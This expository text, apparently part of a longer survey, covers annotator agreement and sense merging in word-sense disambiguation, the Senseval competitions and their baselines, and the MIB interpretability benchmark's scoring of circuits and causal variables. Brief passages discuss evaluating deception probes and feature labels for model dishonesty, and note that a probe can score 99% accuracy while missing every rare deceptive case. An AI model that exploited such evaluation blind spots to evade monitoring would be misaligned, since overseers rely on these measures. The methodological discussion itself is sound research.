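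Philippov and colleagues selected those 363 of the 4,917 items because at least six of eight variants of the language model GPT-5.5 disputed the existing label. The low agreement therefore applies to the hard cases and is weak evidence about the rest of the test set. The reviewers' screen also highlighted senses that an earlier annotator or an automatic system had favoured. Reviewers were told that a highlight was not a hint, but the highlights could still have influenced them, as Philippov and colleagues acknowledge.

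| Study | Annotators | Items | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues | Two separate projects | 30,315 sentences, 191 words | 57% | 0.317 |
| Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig | Professional lexicographers | 1,057 sentences, 4 words | 95%, after arbitration | Not given |
| Snyder and Palmer | Two trained annotators | 2,212 words of running text | 72.5% | Not given |
| Mihalcea and colleagues | Volunteers on the web | Sentences for over 350 words | 67% | 0.58 or 0.35 |
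| Philippov and colleagues | Three professional lexicographers | 363 items that models disputed | 35.5%, all three agreeing | 0.537 |

### Merging senses

Brown, Rood and Palmer give two possible reasons for low agreement on fine-grained senses. Annotators may have too many senses to choose from, in which case showing them fewer at a time could help. Or the distinctions may be too subtle, in which case the dictionary needs broader senses. Most WSD researchers acted on the second explanation and merged senses.

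Ng and colleagues did this automatically. For each word, their program tried merging every pair of senses, kept the merger that raised kappa most, and repeated this until kappa reached 0.8. With the seven WordNet senses of the noun *change*, for example, the two groups of annotators agreed on 38% of 111 sentences, and kappa was slightly below zero. The program reduced the seven senses to two, roughly "modification" and "coins", and agreement became perfect. Across 53 nouns, the average number of senses fell from 7.6 to 4.0 and agreement rose from 63% to 94%.

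For 96 of the 191 words, though, the program had to merge every sense into one before kappa reached its target, which left nothing to disambiguate. The 94% figure is also inflated, because the program chose which senses to merge using the same labels that the researchers then used to measure agreement.

Linguists merged the senses for OntoNotes, a large annotated collection of text. In *OntoNotes*, Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) describe how a linguist grouped a word's WordNet senses and two annotators tried the groups on 50 sentences. If they agreed on fewer than 90%, the linguist revised the groups and the annotators tried again. Annotators worked at least three times as fast with the broader senses. A program trained on the broader senses scored 86.3% on verbs, about 10% higher than its developers had achieved with the original senses.

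In *SemEval-2007 Task 07*, Navigli, Litkowski and Hargraves (2007) made a coarse version of WordNet by mapping its senses to the broader ones in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*. They grouped the senses automatically, checked the grouping by hand, and used the result to label about 6,000 words in five texts. The broad senses came from lexicographers who had no stake in the agreement figures, so this method avoids the circularity in the method of Ng and colleagues.

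Any merger of senses raises agreement somewhat, because it can turn a disagreement into a match but never the reverse. Philippov and colleagues measured how much of the rise is automatic. They re-scored their lexicographers' choices using broader senses from Glite, the language-learning company where most of them work. All three lexicographers then agreed on 63.1% of items, up from 35.5%, and kappa rose from 0.537 to 0.740. The researchers also made 1,000 random mergers with the same number and sizes of groups. These raised kappa by 0.093 on average, compared with 0.203 for Glite's groups, and none of them matched Glite's gain. So a little under half of the improvement would have come from almost any merger of that size, and the rest came from merging senses that the lexicographers confused.

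The random mergers also bear on the question Brown and colleagues raised. These mergers reduced the number of categories just as much, so the reduction cannot explain the whole gain, and the closeness of particular senses must matter too. But the reviewers read the full list of senses before choosing, so the experiment does not show whether a shorter list would have made their task easier.

Broader senses discard information that some users need. In one lexEN item, a court rules that there was "no evidence" that passion had swayed a jury. Two lexicographers chose the everyday sense of *evidence* and the third chose the legal one. Merging the two senses removes the disagreement, and a language learner may lose little, but someone searching legal documents might want them kept apart. OntoNotes groups driving a nail with driving someone mad. Rumshisky and Batiukova point out that its entry for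 *fire* is broader still, with oil firing a furnace and curiosity firing the imagination both under "ignite or become ignited".

Merging senses can also make it harder to tell a good program from a simple one. In Mihalcea and colleagues' task, coarse scoring raised the best system's score from 72.9% to 79.3%. The score for always choosing the most frequent sense rose more, from 55.2% to 64.5%, so the gap narrowed from 17.7 to 14.8 percentage points.

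High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels. Yu, Wu and Hovy (2008) looked for cases in the OntoNotes collection where annotators had agreed on the wrong sense, using WSD programs to pick out suspicious ones. A fixed target such as 90% agreement could encourage this kind of error, because the easiest way for a linguist to reach it may be to write a definition as general as the one that led two annotators to choose the wrong sense of *acquire*.

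### Graded judgments

A sentence can fit two senses that are still worth keeping apart. One lexEN item describes "fundamental insights" into how cancer works. Of the three lexicographers, one chose the sense "involving basic facts or principles", another chose "far-reaching", and the third selected both, commenting that both fitted perfectly. Philippov and colleagues had to drop the item from fine-grained scoring for lack of a majority. But the three may have understood the sentence in the same way and differed only in how they responded to a form that asked for one answer.

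Annotators could instead rate how well each sense fits, much as the raters did for the 2026 SemEval task. They could then rate both senses of *fundamental* highly, which would mark the sentence as ambiguous instead of recording a disagreement. Philippov and colleagues cite Erk and colleagues (2013), who found that annotators' judgments are graded, and McCarthy and colleagues (2016), who found that the uses of some words cluster more readily than those of others. If that is right, a single choice is adequate for *pike*, but graded ratings would suit *application* better.

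Graded ratings need more annotators, since an average of one or two opinions means little. They also give organisers no single right answer, so someone has to decide how far a program's answer may differ from the average. They would not help much with a word like *national*, where each annotator seems to have settled on a different reading of the definitions and might have confidently given a high rating to the sense that fit it. Philippov and colleagues compromise by scoring against a single majority label while publishing every reviewer's choice, so that other researchers can use the full range of opinions.

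### Whether agreement limits scores

Many researchers have treated human agreement as a ceiling on what a WSD program can score. The idea goes back to Gale, Church and Yarowsky (1992), in *Estimating Upper and Lower Bounds on the Performance of Word-Sense Disambiguation Programs*. Their lower bound was the score from always choosing a word's most common sense, about 75% for ambiguous words. Their upper bound was the rate at which human judges agree, because they assumed that this rate is the main limit on researchers' ability to measure performance.

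Gale and colleagues showed how much the limit set by human agreement depends on the task. In an earlier experiment by Julia Jorgensen, nine people sorted sentences containing common nouns into groups by sense, and they agreed only 68% of the time. If judges agree less often than the 75% that a trivial program scores, their labels are of little use for showing that a better program is better. Gale and colleagues therefore designed an easier task. Five judges, including three of the researchers, read 82 pairs of lines from an encyclopedia and decided only whether both lines used a word in the same sense. On average they matched the majority 96.8% of the time. This left room to measure improvement, but the judges were no longer labelling each use with a sense.

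Later researchers used the ceiling to explain why programs had stopped improving. Snyder and Palmer thought the best Senseval-3 systems had "hit a wall" at 65–70%, which did not surprise them because annotators typically agreed on 70–75%. They expected little further progress until dictionaries had broader and better-explained senses. Yet in the lexical-sample task of the same competition, the best system scored 72.9%, above the volunteers' 67% agreement. The fairer comparison is with the volunteers' 62.8% agreement on single words, because the 67% includes easy items, such as proper names, that the organisers left out of the test.

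*The Basque task*, by Agirre, Garcia and colleagues, who organised that task at Senseval-2, explains how a program can score as high as the rate at which human annotators agree. Two linguistics students labelled sentences for 40 words and agreed on 75%, while the best program scored 75.7%. The students' disagreements were mostly systematic, because each student had interpreted a definition differently and applied that reading to a whole set of sentences. A third student, acting as referee, then chose one reading for the set. The programs were trained on two thirds of the refereed sentences and tested on the other third, so they could learn the referee's reading. Agirre and colleagues point out that a program simply imitates one person and adds no interpretation of its own.

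They also argued that the students themselves would have scored lower than the programs against the final answers. This does not seem to follow from their figures. Suppose that two annotators agree on 75 sentences out of 100 and a referee picks one of their two answers for each of the remaining 25. One annotator or the other is then right on every sentence, so their scores average 87.5%, and one of them can score as low as 75% only if the other scores 100%. In general, if two annotators agree on a share *a* of the items, their average score against the refereed answers is

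(1 + *a*) / 2

provided that the referee leaves their shared answers alone and never picks a third sense. The main conclusion of Agirre and colleagues survives, and the arithmetic gives another reason for it: even people would normally score above their own rate of agreement.

Bevilacqua, Pasini and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Trends in Word Sense Disambiguation*, report that WSD systems had broken through an "80% glass ceiling" set by inter-annotator agreement. For Senseval-3, one of the five test sets in the standard collection, the formula implies that an agreement of 72.5% corresponds to an average annotator score of about 86%, so a system could pass 80% and still do worse than the annotators. By 2026 the best language models scored about 95% on lexEN, which has corrected labels, and no figure for agreement between two annotators had proved to be a firm limit.

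Errors in the gold standard still limit how high a program can score. If 5% of the labels are wrong in ways that nobody could predict, a perfect program will score 95%. Repeating the whole labelling procedure, as the Senseval-1 organisers did, is more useful for estimating this limit than comparing two annotators' first attempts. The limit applies only to unpredictable errors, because if the same mistakes run through the training data, a program can learn them and gain credit for repeating them.

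### Labels for features

Agreement is harder to measure for feature labels than for word senses, because WSD annotators choose from a list, whereas someone labelling an SAE feature has to write a description. If one person writes "legal citations" and another writes "references to court cases", kappa can't be used to measure whether they agree, because it needs fixed categories. Researchers can instead give several people the same description and a fresh set of passages, and ask them which passages it fits.

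Chance agreement would then be very high, since most features are active on only a small share of text. Suppose two people read 1,000 passages and each decides that a description fits 20 of them. If they give the same answer on 970 passages, their raw agreement is 97%. But chance agreement is 0.02² + 0.98², or about 0.96, so kappa is only 0.23. Only 5 of the passages they chose are the same. A benchmark that reported only the 97% would make a vague description look clear.

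Benchmark designers also have to separate agreement between people from agreement with the model. If two people choose the same passages but the feature is inactive on many of them, either the description is clear but wrong, or the feature has gaps like those Chanin and colleagues found in their spelling features. If the two people choose different passages, the description needs to be rewritten before a comparison with the feature's activity can be very informative.

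The lexEN review offers a way to check a language model that writes descriptions in place of a person. Philippov and colleagues compared how well lexicographers agreed with each other and with three leading models on the 307 reviewed items that had a majority label. On fine senses, the average kappa was 0.600 between pairs of lexicographers and 0.551 between a lexicographer and a model, a statistically significant difference. On coarse senses, the figures were 0.805 and 0.812, which did not differ significantly.

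Whether a model could replace an expert therefore depended on how fine the distinctions were. The same may well be true of labelling features, although evidence from word senses cannot settle the question. A model might reliably judge whether a feature concerns dishonesty in general, but be less reliable in judging whether it responds to lies told by the model being studied or by characters in a story. If a safety argument depends on that distinction, the people checking the labels need to measure agreement on it directly, with at least two of them labelling the same features as the labelling model.

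## Word sense competitions and simple baselines

### Senseval-1 and the Lesk algorithm

The organisers of Senseval-1 scored seventeen English systems against the answers that lexicographers had settled on. Ten of the systems were supervised, meaning they learned from sentences already labelled with the senses of each test word. The other seven did not use such sentences. The test had 8,448 items for 35 words. The organisers sampled words across a range of frequencies and numbers of senses because critics had complained that researchers in earlier experiments chose their test words arbitrarily.

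Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig put the state of the art at 75–80% for words with training sentences. The best systems scored over 80% on nouns and about 70% on verbs. To find out how much a program could achieve by very simple means, the organisers also ran several baselines. The strongest were versions of an algorithm that Michael Lesk published in 1986, which compares the sentence with the dictionary entry for each sense. The basic version in Senseval-1 worked like this:

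1. Collect the different words in the sentence around the target word.
2. For each sense of the target word, find which of these words also occur in its definition or example sentences.
3. Add up the weights of the shared words. The weight of a word *w* is −log *p*(*w*), where *p*(*w*) is the share of the dictionary's definitions and examples that contain it.
4. Choose the sense with the highest total.

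In the sentence "The cook served pike with carp", *pike* could mean a fish or a weapon. A dictionary might define the fish as "a large freshwater fish with sharp teeth", with the example "they caught carp and pike in the lake", and the weapon as "a long spear with a steel point", with the example "soldiers held the pike against cavalry". Both entries contain *the* and *with*, but only the entry for the fish contains *carp*. If *the* occurs in half of the dictionary's definitions and examples, *with* in a quarter and *carp* in one in 1,024, their weights (using logarithms to base 2) are 1, 2 and 10. The weights of the words each entry shares with the sentence add up to 13 for the fish and 3 for the weapon.

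For a fair comparison with the supervised systems, the organisers ran another version of the Lesk baseline that also looked for shared words in the training sentences for each sense. Most systems scored below the Lesk baseline for their type. On the roughly 2,500 verb items, no system improved on the best baseline's error rate by more than 2%.

### Lower scores and clearer progress

Senseval-2 took its English senses from WordNet, and scores fell. In the verb part of the lexical sample, the best system that answered every item scored 57.6%. Palmer, Fellbaum and colleagues suggest several reasons in *English Tasks*. WordNet divides verbs more finely than Hector, the organisers had deliberately chosen difficult verbs, and systems typically had half as many training sentences per verb as in Senseval-1.

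The baselines fell further than the systems' scores. Always choosing a verb's most frequent sense in the training data scored 40.3%, and the Lesk version with training sentences scored 44.5%. The best systems were now well ahead of every baseline, whereas in Senseval-1, according to Palmer and colleagues, none had been significantly better than the strongest one. Comparing only the systems' scores would have made the field seem to have gone backwards.

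Lesk's algorithm depended heavily on the dictionary. Hector's entries were full of examples from real text, which gave the algorithm plenty of words to match. With WordNet, the version without training sentences scored only 18.1% on the verbs, and a version that used definitions alone scored 8.8%, hardly better than random choice at 8.5%. Fernández-Amorós, Gonzalo and Verdejo, in *The Role of Conceptual Relations in Word Sense Disambiguation*, ran Lesk on all the nouns in SemCor and got 27.4%, slightly below random choice at 28.5%.

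Word matching may have contributed little even to the stronger Lesk version's results. This version favours common senses because they have more training sentences, and so more words to match. Pedersen compared which Senseval-2 items each method got right in *Assessing System Agreement and Instance Difficulty in the Lexical Sample Tasks*. The stronger Lesk version and the most frequent sense baseline got nearly the same items right and wrong, with a kappa of 0.87 for nouns, 0.88 for verbs and 0.99 for adjectives. The most frequent sense is therefore the more informative baseline to track across competitions.

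A system's lead in percentage points can be misleading when the baseline is high. It helps to calculate the share of the baseline's errors that the system removes:

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *s* is the system's score and *b* the baseline's. The formula has the same form as kappa, with the baseline in place of chance agreement. If a word's main sense covers 90% of its uses, a system with 92% accuracy sounds excellent, but it removes only (0.92 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or a fifth, of the baseline's errors.

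| Test | Most frequent sense | Best system | Baseline errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-1, words with training data | 56.4% | 77.1% | 47% |
| Senseval-2, lexical sample | 47.4% | 64.2% | 32% |
| Senseval-2, all words | about 57% | 69.0% | 28% |
| Senseval-3, lexical sample | 55.2% | 72.9% | 40% |
| Senseval-3, all words | 60.9% or 62.4% | 65.2% | 11% or 7% |

The figures for Senseval-1 and the Senseval-2 lexical sample come from Pedersen's *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Ensembles of Decision Trees* and include revised results that teams submitted later. Pedersen also found 85 items in Senseval-1 that the most frequent sense baseline and a single-rule classifier both got right, but that three good systems, including the top two, all got wrong.

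By 2004 the competitions had grown considerably. *Senseval 3* (2004), an announcement by SIGLEX, the professional group that endorsed the series, reports 55 teams and over 160 systems across 14 tasks. In the English all-words task, however, only five of 26 systems reached the higher of two baseline figures, 62.4%. Snyder and Palmer had not calculated a baseline themselves. Two participants sent them the figures, both obtained by always choosing the first sense that WordNet lists. Snyder and Palmer think the figures differed probably because the two programs treated hyphenated words and multi-word expressions differently. The winner scored 4.3 points above the lower baseline and 2.8 above the higher one.

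The baseline could outscore every system in a task. In Kilgarriff's summary of Senseval-2, the better of the two systems in the Estonian all-words task scored 67%, against a baseline of 85%. For Korean, the best system beat the baseline by 74% to 71%.

### Close to the baseline until 2017

Raganato and colleagues merged the five English all-words test sets and ran leading systems on all of them under the same conditions. For each test set, the table shows the score from always choosing a word's most frequent sense in SemCor and the score of the best system trained on SemCor.

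| Test set | Most frequent sense | Best SemCor-trained system | Lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senseval-2 | 65.6 | 72.2 | 6.6 |
| Senseval-3 | 66.0 | 70.4 | 4.4 |
| SemEval-2007 | 54.5 | 62.6 | 8.1 |
| SemEval-2013 | 63.8 | 67.3 | 3.5 |
| SemEval-2015 | 67.1 | 71.9 | 4.8 |

On Senseval-3, the lead over the baseline was about the same in 2017 as in 2004. On Senseval-2, the 2017 lead was smaller than the winner's 12-point lead in 2001. The 2001 baseline did not try to recognise multi-word expressions, which probably explains some of that 12-point lead. The comparison is rough because the merged test sets differ somewhat from the originals.

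Systems that used only dictionaries and similar resources did worse. Their natural baseline was choosing the first sense in WordNet, which scored 65.2% over the five sets combined. Only Babelfy beat this baseline, with 65.5%, and it fell back on WordNet's first sense for 63% of the items.

Systems began to pull clearly ahead when they used BERT, a language model Google released in 2018. In a public table of scores on the test sets from Raganato and colleagues, a system using ELMo, a slightly earlier language model, scored 69.6% on Senseval-3. A simple classifier on top of BERT scored 73.6%, and a later system called ConSeC scored 79.9%.

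### Why one sense dominates

The baseline is strong because most words have one sense that is much more frequent than the rest. Kilgarriff (2004) explained this with a simple model in *How Dominant is the Commonest Sense of a Word?*. He treated a word's senses as independent draws from all the senses in a body of text, and assumed that the number of senses occurring *x* times is proportional to 1 / (*x*(*x* + 1)), which is roughly how word frequencies behave. In this model, rare senses vastly outnumber frequent ones, so a frequent sense will usually share its word with a rare one.

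Suppose a word with two senses occurs 101 times. The likelihood of a 100-to-1 split is proportional to 1 / (100 × 101) × 1 / (1 × 2), or about 1 in 20,000. For a 51-to-50 split, it is proportional to 1 / (51 × 52) × 1 / (50 × 51), or about 1 in 6.8 million, so the uneven split is about 335 times as likely. When Kilgarriff replaced the formula with word frequencies from the Brown corpus, a collection of American texts, the uneven split was still 99 times as likely.

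The senses in SemCor are less uneven in frequency than the model predicts. For two-sense words that occurred about 50 times, the main sense covered 83% of uses on average, while the model predicted 90–92%. Kilgarriff's explanation is that the model suits words like *pike*, where a dictionary has to list the weapon however rare it is. It suits words like *generous* less well, because their meanings blend into one another and a lexicographer will give one of them a separate entry only if it is fairly common.

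Annotators may exaggerate how often the main sense occurs. Fernández-Amorós and colleagues argue that people who label running text meet a new word each time and tend to pick the first sense that seems to fit. WordNet lists the most common sense first, so this habit would favour the baseline of always choosing the first sense. That baseline scored 70.0% on SemCor's nouns, but the figure is also somewhat circular because WordNet's editors ordered the senses by their frequency in SemCor.

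Unevenness is a better guide to a word's difficulty than the number of senses it has. Researchers measure it with entropy:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

where *p* is the share of a word's uses that have a given sense, and the sum runs over all its senses. Entropy is 1 for two equally common senses but only 0.47 for a split of 90 to 10. In Senseval-1, the adjectives *generous* and *slight* both had six senses, but the entropy of *generous* was 2.30 and that of *slight* was 1.28, because most uses of *slight* had the same few senses.

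Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig found that system scores across the Senseval-1 tasks correlated more strongly with entropy (−0.51) than with the number of senses (−0.26). For supervised systems, the correlation with entropy was −0.70. Nouns had more senses than verbs on average but lower entropy, and systems did better on nouns. The Senseval-2 verbs followed a similar pattern, with systems averaging 90% on *collaborate* (entropy 0.44) and 22% on *turn* (entropy 4.79).

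Organisers can raise or lower everyone's scores through their choice of words. Kilgarriff suspected that lexical samples favour words with evenly balanced senses, since a word with the same sense in 99 of 100 sentences hardly seems worth testing. For Senseval-1 he deliberately included *amazing*, for which the dictionary had only one sense, which puzzled the other researchers. He concluded that nobody had properly shown that WSD systems could beat the baseline on ordinary text. BERT-based systems have since made that conclusion hard to maintain for the standard all-words sets, but his point about selection still holds. A system's lead over the baseline may be much larger on words chosen for their difficulty than on words as they occur in use.

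### Systems that skip items

Some systems had high precision because they answered only a small part of the test. In the Senseval-2 verb task, one team entered two versions of a system. One had a precision of 84.6%, the highest in the task, but a recall of 22.9%, which means it answered only 27% of the items (recall divided by precision). The other answered 96% of the items with a precision of 51.4%.

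If both versions gave the same answers wherever the cautious one answered, the fuller version got only about 38% of the extra items right, slightly below the most frequent sense baseline's score on all the verbs. The cautious version had evidently picked out the easier items. That ability can be useful, but a reader who saw only the 84.6% would mistake it for skill at disambiguation.

A similar case occurred in Senseval-3. The all-words system with the highest precision, 72.9%, answered about 60% of the items and came 21st of 26 by recall. To match the winner's recall of 65.1%, it would have needed to get 53% of the skipped items right. We cannot tell from its score whether it could have, because the skipped items may have been harder. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig had noticed this problem in Senseval-1. They had no difficulty rating for each item, so they could not tell whether two systems that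 answered different items had chosen equally hard ones.

Scores also depend on how missing answers are counted. Snyder and Palmer published two sets of scores because they did not know what each team had intended by a missing answer. In the first, they treated it as a claim that no WordNet sense fitted, which was correct whenever the annotators had said the same. In the second, they left missing answers out of precision but counted them against recall. Average precision was 52.2% under the first rule and 57.4% under the second.

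Organisers can avoid much of the confusion by requiring every system to answer every item and give a confidence score for each answer. They can then calculate precision at several levels of coverage, and compare systems with each other and with the baseline at the same level. A fair comparison also has to use the same items, since two systems can each answer 60% of a test and have only a third of those items in common.

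### Rare senses

An average over all items can hide complete failure on rare senses. Suppose a word has 100 test sentences, 90 for its main sense and 10 for a rare one. System A gets all 90 right and 2 of the 10, while System B gets 84 of the 90 right and 8 of the 10. Both score 92%, but A finds the rare sense 20% of the time and B finds it 80%. If the organisers instead average the accuracies for the two senses, A scores 60% and B about 87%, and the most frequent sense baseline falls from 90% to 50%.

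The systems that Raganato and colleagues tested in 2017 seem to have been closer to System A. Several chose the main sense for more than 75% of the items, although it was correct for only about 65%, so they must have chosen it wrongly for at least a tenth of all items.

Pedersen grouped the 4,328 items in the Senseval-2 English lexical sample by how many of 23 systems and baselines had solved them. The 262 items that none had solved had an average of only 8 training examples of the correct sense, while the items that 18 had solved had an average of 113. The average did not rise consistently, and was 47 for the 28 items that all 23 had solved. Some words had more training sentences than others, or senses that were easier to tell apart. Still, the failures were concentrated where a sense had few examples, a pattern that the overall scores do not show.

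More training data would not necessarily solve the problem, because most new sentences containing a word will use its main sense. The organisers may have to search for examples of a rare sense and report the results on them separately from those on ordinary text. The same reasoning would apply to a probe for deception. If 1% of the test transcripts were deceptive, the probe could reach 99% accuracy without detecting any of them.

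### A baseline with access to labels

The most frequent sense baseline has an advantage over some of the systems it is supposed to test. It relies on counts of word senses in labelled text, and many systems have no such text to learn from. In the Senseval-2 English lexical sample, the best of these systems scored 40%, below the baseline's 48%. Kilgarriff took this objection to the baseline seriously, because most languages and types of text don't have enough labelled data for those counts.

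The Senseval organisers responded by dividing the systems into two groups, according to whether they used training data. For systems that did not, the 40% was well above the 16% scored by a baseline that also lacked the labels. The objection is weak for supervised systems because they have the same labels as their baseline and also see the sentence, so those that cannot beat it are getting little from the context.

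WordNet's first sense is harder to classify. Raganato and colleagues classed it as a baseline for systems without labelled training data, although the order of the senses comes from labelled text. They reasoned that the order is already part of WordNet, so any system can use it, as Babelfy did.

Another reply is that a program can estimate the main sense from unlabelled text. In *Finding Predominant Word Senses in Untagged Text*, McCarthy, Koeling and colleagues first found the 50 nouns that occurred in contexts most similar to those of a given noun. For *star*, such a list includes *superstar* and *actor* as well as *galaxy* and *planet*. They then divided each neighbour's weight among the senses of *star* according to how close each sense is to that neighbour in WordNet, and chose the sense with the highest total. Always using this sense gave a precision of 64% on the Senseval-2 nouns,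 compared with 69% for the most common sense in SemCor. Most of the baseline's precision can therefore be achieved without labelled sentences, though the method still needs WordNet, which people built by hand.

Re-estimating a word's main sense also helps when the labelled text is small or of the wrong kind. SemCor has so few examples of *tiger* that WordNet, in the edition McCarthy and colleagues used, lists "audacious person" before the animal. WordNet's main sense of *star* in that edition is the celestial body, which would be a poor guess in celebrity news. When McCarthy and colleagues applied their method to sports reports, the main sense of *tie* changed from something worn round the neck to a drawn match.

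The most common sense within the test articles was a much stronger guide. Where the researchers could identify one, it was right for 92% of the nouns. No real system could find these senses this way, because doing so requires the answers, but the result suggests how much a program might gain by working out what a text is about before it looks at individual sentences. Kilgarriff thought such a program could well beat one that focused on disambiguating each use, and he wanted future competitions to give credit for this approach. The Senseval tests had mostly supplied only a few sentences around each word, which left little opportunity to try it.

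## Shared comparisons of interpretability methods

Until recently, interpretability researchers mostly tested each new method on their own choice of model and behaviour. In 2025 they gained a shared benchmark and a public competition, which together are the nearest counterpart to Senseval. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which gives every method the same models, tasks, data and scoring rules. Later that year BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, used MIB for a shared task, which the organisers describe in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025).

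### Tasks and test sets

MIB has two tracks. In the circuit localisation track, entrants rank a model's components and connections by their importance for a task. In the causal variable track, they identify the part of an activation that holds a named intermediate value, such as the carried digit in an addition.

| Task | What the model has to do | Training items | Private test items |
|---|---|---|---|
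| Indirect object identification | Complete a sentence with the right name | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Arithmetic | Add or subtract numbers of up to two digits | 34,400 (addition), 17,400 (subtraction) | 1,000 for each |
| Multiple choice | Pick the letter of a colour stated in the question | 110 | 50 |
| ARC | Answer school science questions | 2,251 (easy), 1,119 (hard) | 1,188 and 586 |
| RAVEL (causal variables only) | Give a city's country, continent or language | 100,000 | 1,000 in a single test set |

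Researchers had already studied the indirect object and arithmetic tasks heavily. Mueller and colleagues added the multiple-choice and ARC tasks because few had studied them, which makes it harder to score well by tuning a method to familiar tasks. The four models range from GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, to Llama 3.1, with 8 billion, so the results are only indirect evidence about the largest current models.

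Most tasks have a public and a private test set. Entrants can check their methods on the public set but must upload their results to a leaderboard to get a score on the private one. According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page, they can upload at most twice a week. In the indirect object task, the private set also uses names that do not occur in the public data.

### Scoring a circuit

In MIB, researchers test a circuit by overwriting everything outside it with values from a second prompt with a different answer, called a counterfactual. For the prompt "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the key to", the counterfactual could have Anna giving the key, so that the answer changes from Anna to Tom. The test works like this:

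1. Run the model on the counterfactual and record its activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt, but overwrite everything outside the circuit with the recorded values.
3. Measure *m*, the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom".

If the circuit does all the work, the model should still prefer Anna. Suppose *m* is 4 for the intact model *N* and −4 for the empty circuit ∅, where the researchers have overwritten everything. If *m* is 2 with the circuit *C* left alone, the circuit has preserved 6 of the 8 points between the two extremes. This proportion is its faithfulness:

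*f* = (*m*(*C*) − *m*(∅)) / (*m*(*N*) − *m*(∅)) = (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.75

Subtracting *m*(∅) gives the empty circuit a score of 0, and the division gives the intact model a score of 1. A circuit can score above 1 because some components push the model towards the wrong answer. If a circuit leaves those out and *m* rises to 8, *f* is 1.5.

Whether 1.5 is better than 1 depends on the researcher's aim. Someone looking for the parts that help a model do a task may be pleased, but someone trying to describe what the model actually does has missed something. Mueller and colleagues found that earlier work often mixed up these aims, so they defined a score for each. Both cover circuits of many sizes, where *k* is the share of the model's connections that the circuit may include:

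CPR = ∫ *f*(*Cₖ*) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*Cₖ*)| d*k*

CPR, the integrated circuit performance ratio, rewards high faithfulness without limit. CMD, the integrated circuit-model distance, penalises any departure from the intact model, and its best value is 0. The evaluators measure *f* at a few sizes and join the points with straight lines to estimate the areas. With only four sizes, two methods might compare as follows:

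| Method | *f* at 0% | *f* at 20% | *f* at 60% | *f* at 100% | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 0.45 |

For method A, the three strips under the curve have areas of 0.08, 0.36 and 0.40, so its CPR is 0.84. B has the better CPR, but A has the better CMD.

MIB tests circuits at ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100% of the connections, and weights them unequally. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which introduces a newer circuit method, gives the sum from which the weights can be calculated. The circuit with half the connections accounts for 40% of the CPR weight, while the four circuits with 1% or fewer together account for about 1.4%. A method therefore earns very little credit for finding a circuit small enough for a person to study.

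By the same arithmetic, a method whose circuits recovered nothing until they included the whole model would have a CMD of about 0.75, and random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. The best methods did far better. Most were attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of overwriting each connection without running the model separately for each one. The best method overall had a CMD of 0.01 for Llama on indirect objects and 0.22 on the hard science questions.

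Measuring each connection's effect exactly did not always help. It gave a CMD of 0.02 for GPT-2 on indirect objects but 0.49 for Qwen 2.5, where the best attribution method scored 0.01. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because exact measurement is slow. Exact measurement also tests one connection at a time, and the combined effect of several connections can differ from the sum of their individual effects.

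### Locating a named variable

A researcher in the causal variable track might hypothesise that a model adding 17 + 25 stores the 1 to carry. The sum 30 + 47 has no carry. If the researcher has found the right part of the activation, copying it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. The score is the share of such swaps that produce the predicted answer.

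Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to copy. DAS, the supervised method, learns directions in the activation that make the swaps succeed. For neurons and SAE features, they trained a filter to pick the most useful ones from a fixed set. As a baseline, they copied the whole activation. The table gives the percentage of successful swaps, averaged over the model's layers.

| Variable and model | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
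|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the right option, Gemma 2 | 77 | 63 | 51 | 44 |
| Position of the right option, Llama 3.1 | 77 | 66 | 58 | 46 |
| City's country, Gemma 2 | 57 | 53 | 49 | 49 |
| City's country, Llama 3.1 | 58 | 53 | 50 | 47 |
| Carried digit, Gemma 2 | 31 | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Carried digit, Llama 3.1 | 54 | 47 | 38 | 35 |

DAS did best in most cases, which is unsurprising because it trains its directions on the quantity the benchmark measures. Mueller and colleagues treat DAS as a target for methods without this advantage. SAEs are meant to provide better units than neurons, so it is more informative that their features generally did no better than neurons when the same kind of filter selected both.

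The simple baseline also showed that one test was easy. When the variable was the letter of the right answer, copying the whole activation worked on 100% of multiple-choice swaps at Gemma's best layer, compared with 97% for DAS. A high score at the best layer is therefore weak evidence that a method can isolate that variable.

A low score can also have more than one cause. No method did better than chance at finding the carried digit in Gemma, and Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have no such variable. In that case, the methods lose points for failing to find something that does not exist. The WordNet systems in Senseval-1 ran a similar risk, but the organisers could at least check for it by reading both dictionaries.

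This track also excludes every item where the model answers the original prompt or a counterfactual wrongly. That is reasonable for testing a hypothesis about how the model succeeds, but the scores don't measure how well the methods explain failures, which a safety reviewer may care about most.

### The 2025 competition

Four teams submitted a total of ten methods to the BlackboxNLP shared task, far fewer teams than took part in Senseval-1. Three teams entered the circuit track and one entered the causal variable track.

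Two teams found better circuits. One averaged the importance scores from several methods. Its best combination had a CPR of 2.43 for GPT-2 on indirect objects, compared with 1.85 for the strongest all-round method in the original paper, although exact measurement had already reached 2.30. The other team noticed that a connection could seem helpful in one sample of the training data and harmful in another, so it repeatedly resampled the data and removed connections whose estimated effect changed sign. It also changed how it selected from the remaining connections, so the filter may not account for all of the improvement.

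The second team's circuits had the lowest CMD, or tied for it, in several columns of the results, but often by only 0.01. For Llama on multiple choice, their CMD was much worse than that of a basic attribution method (0.45 against 0.09), but their CPR was better (1.22 against 1.00). Arad and colleagues conclude that no method was a clear winner and that the best one seems to depend on the metric.

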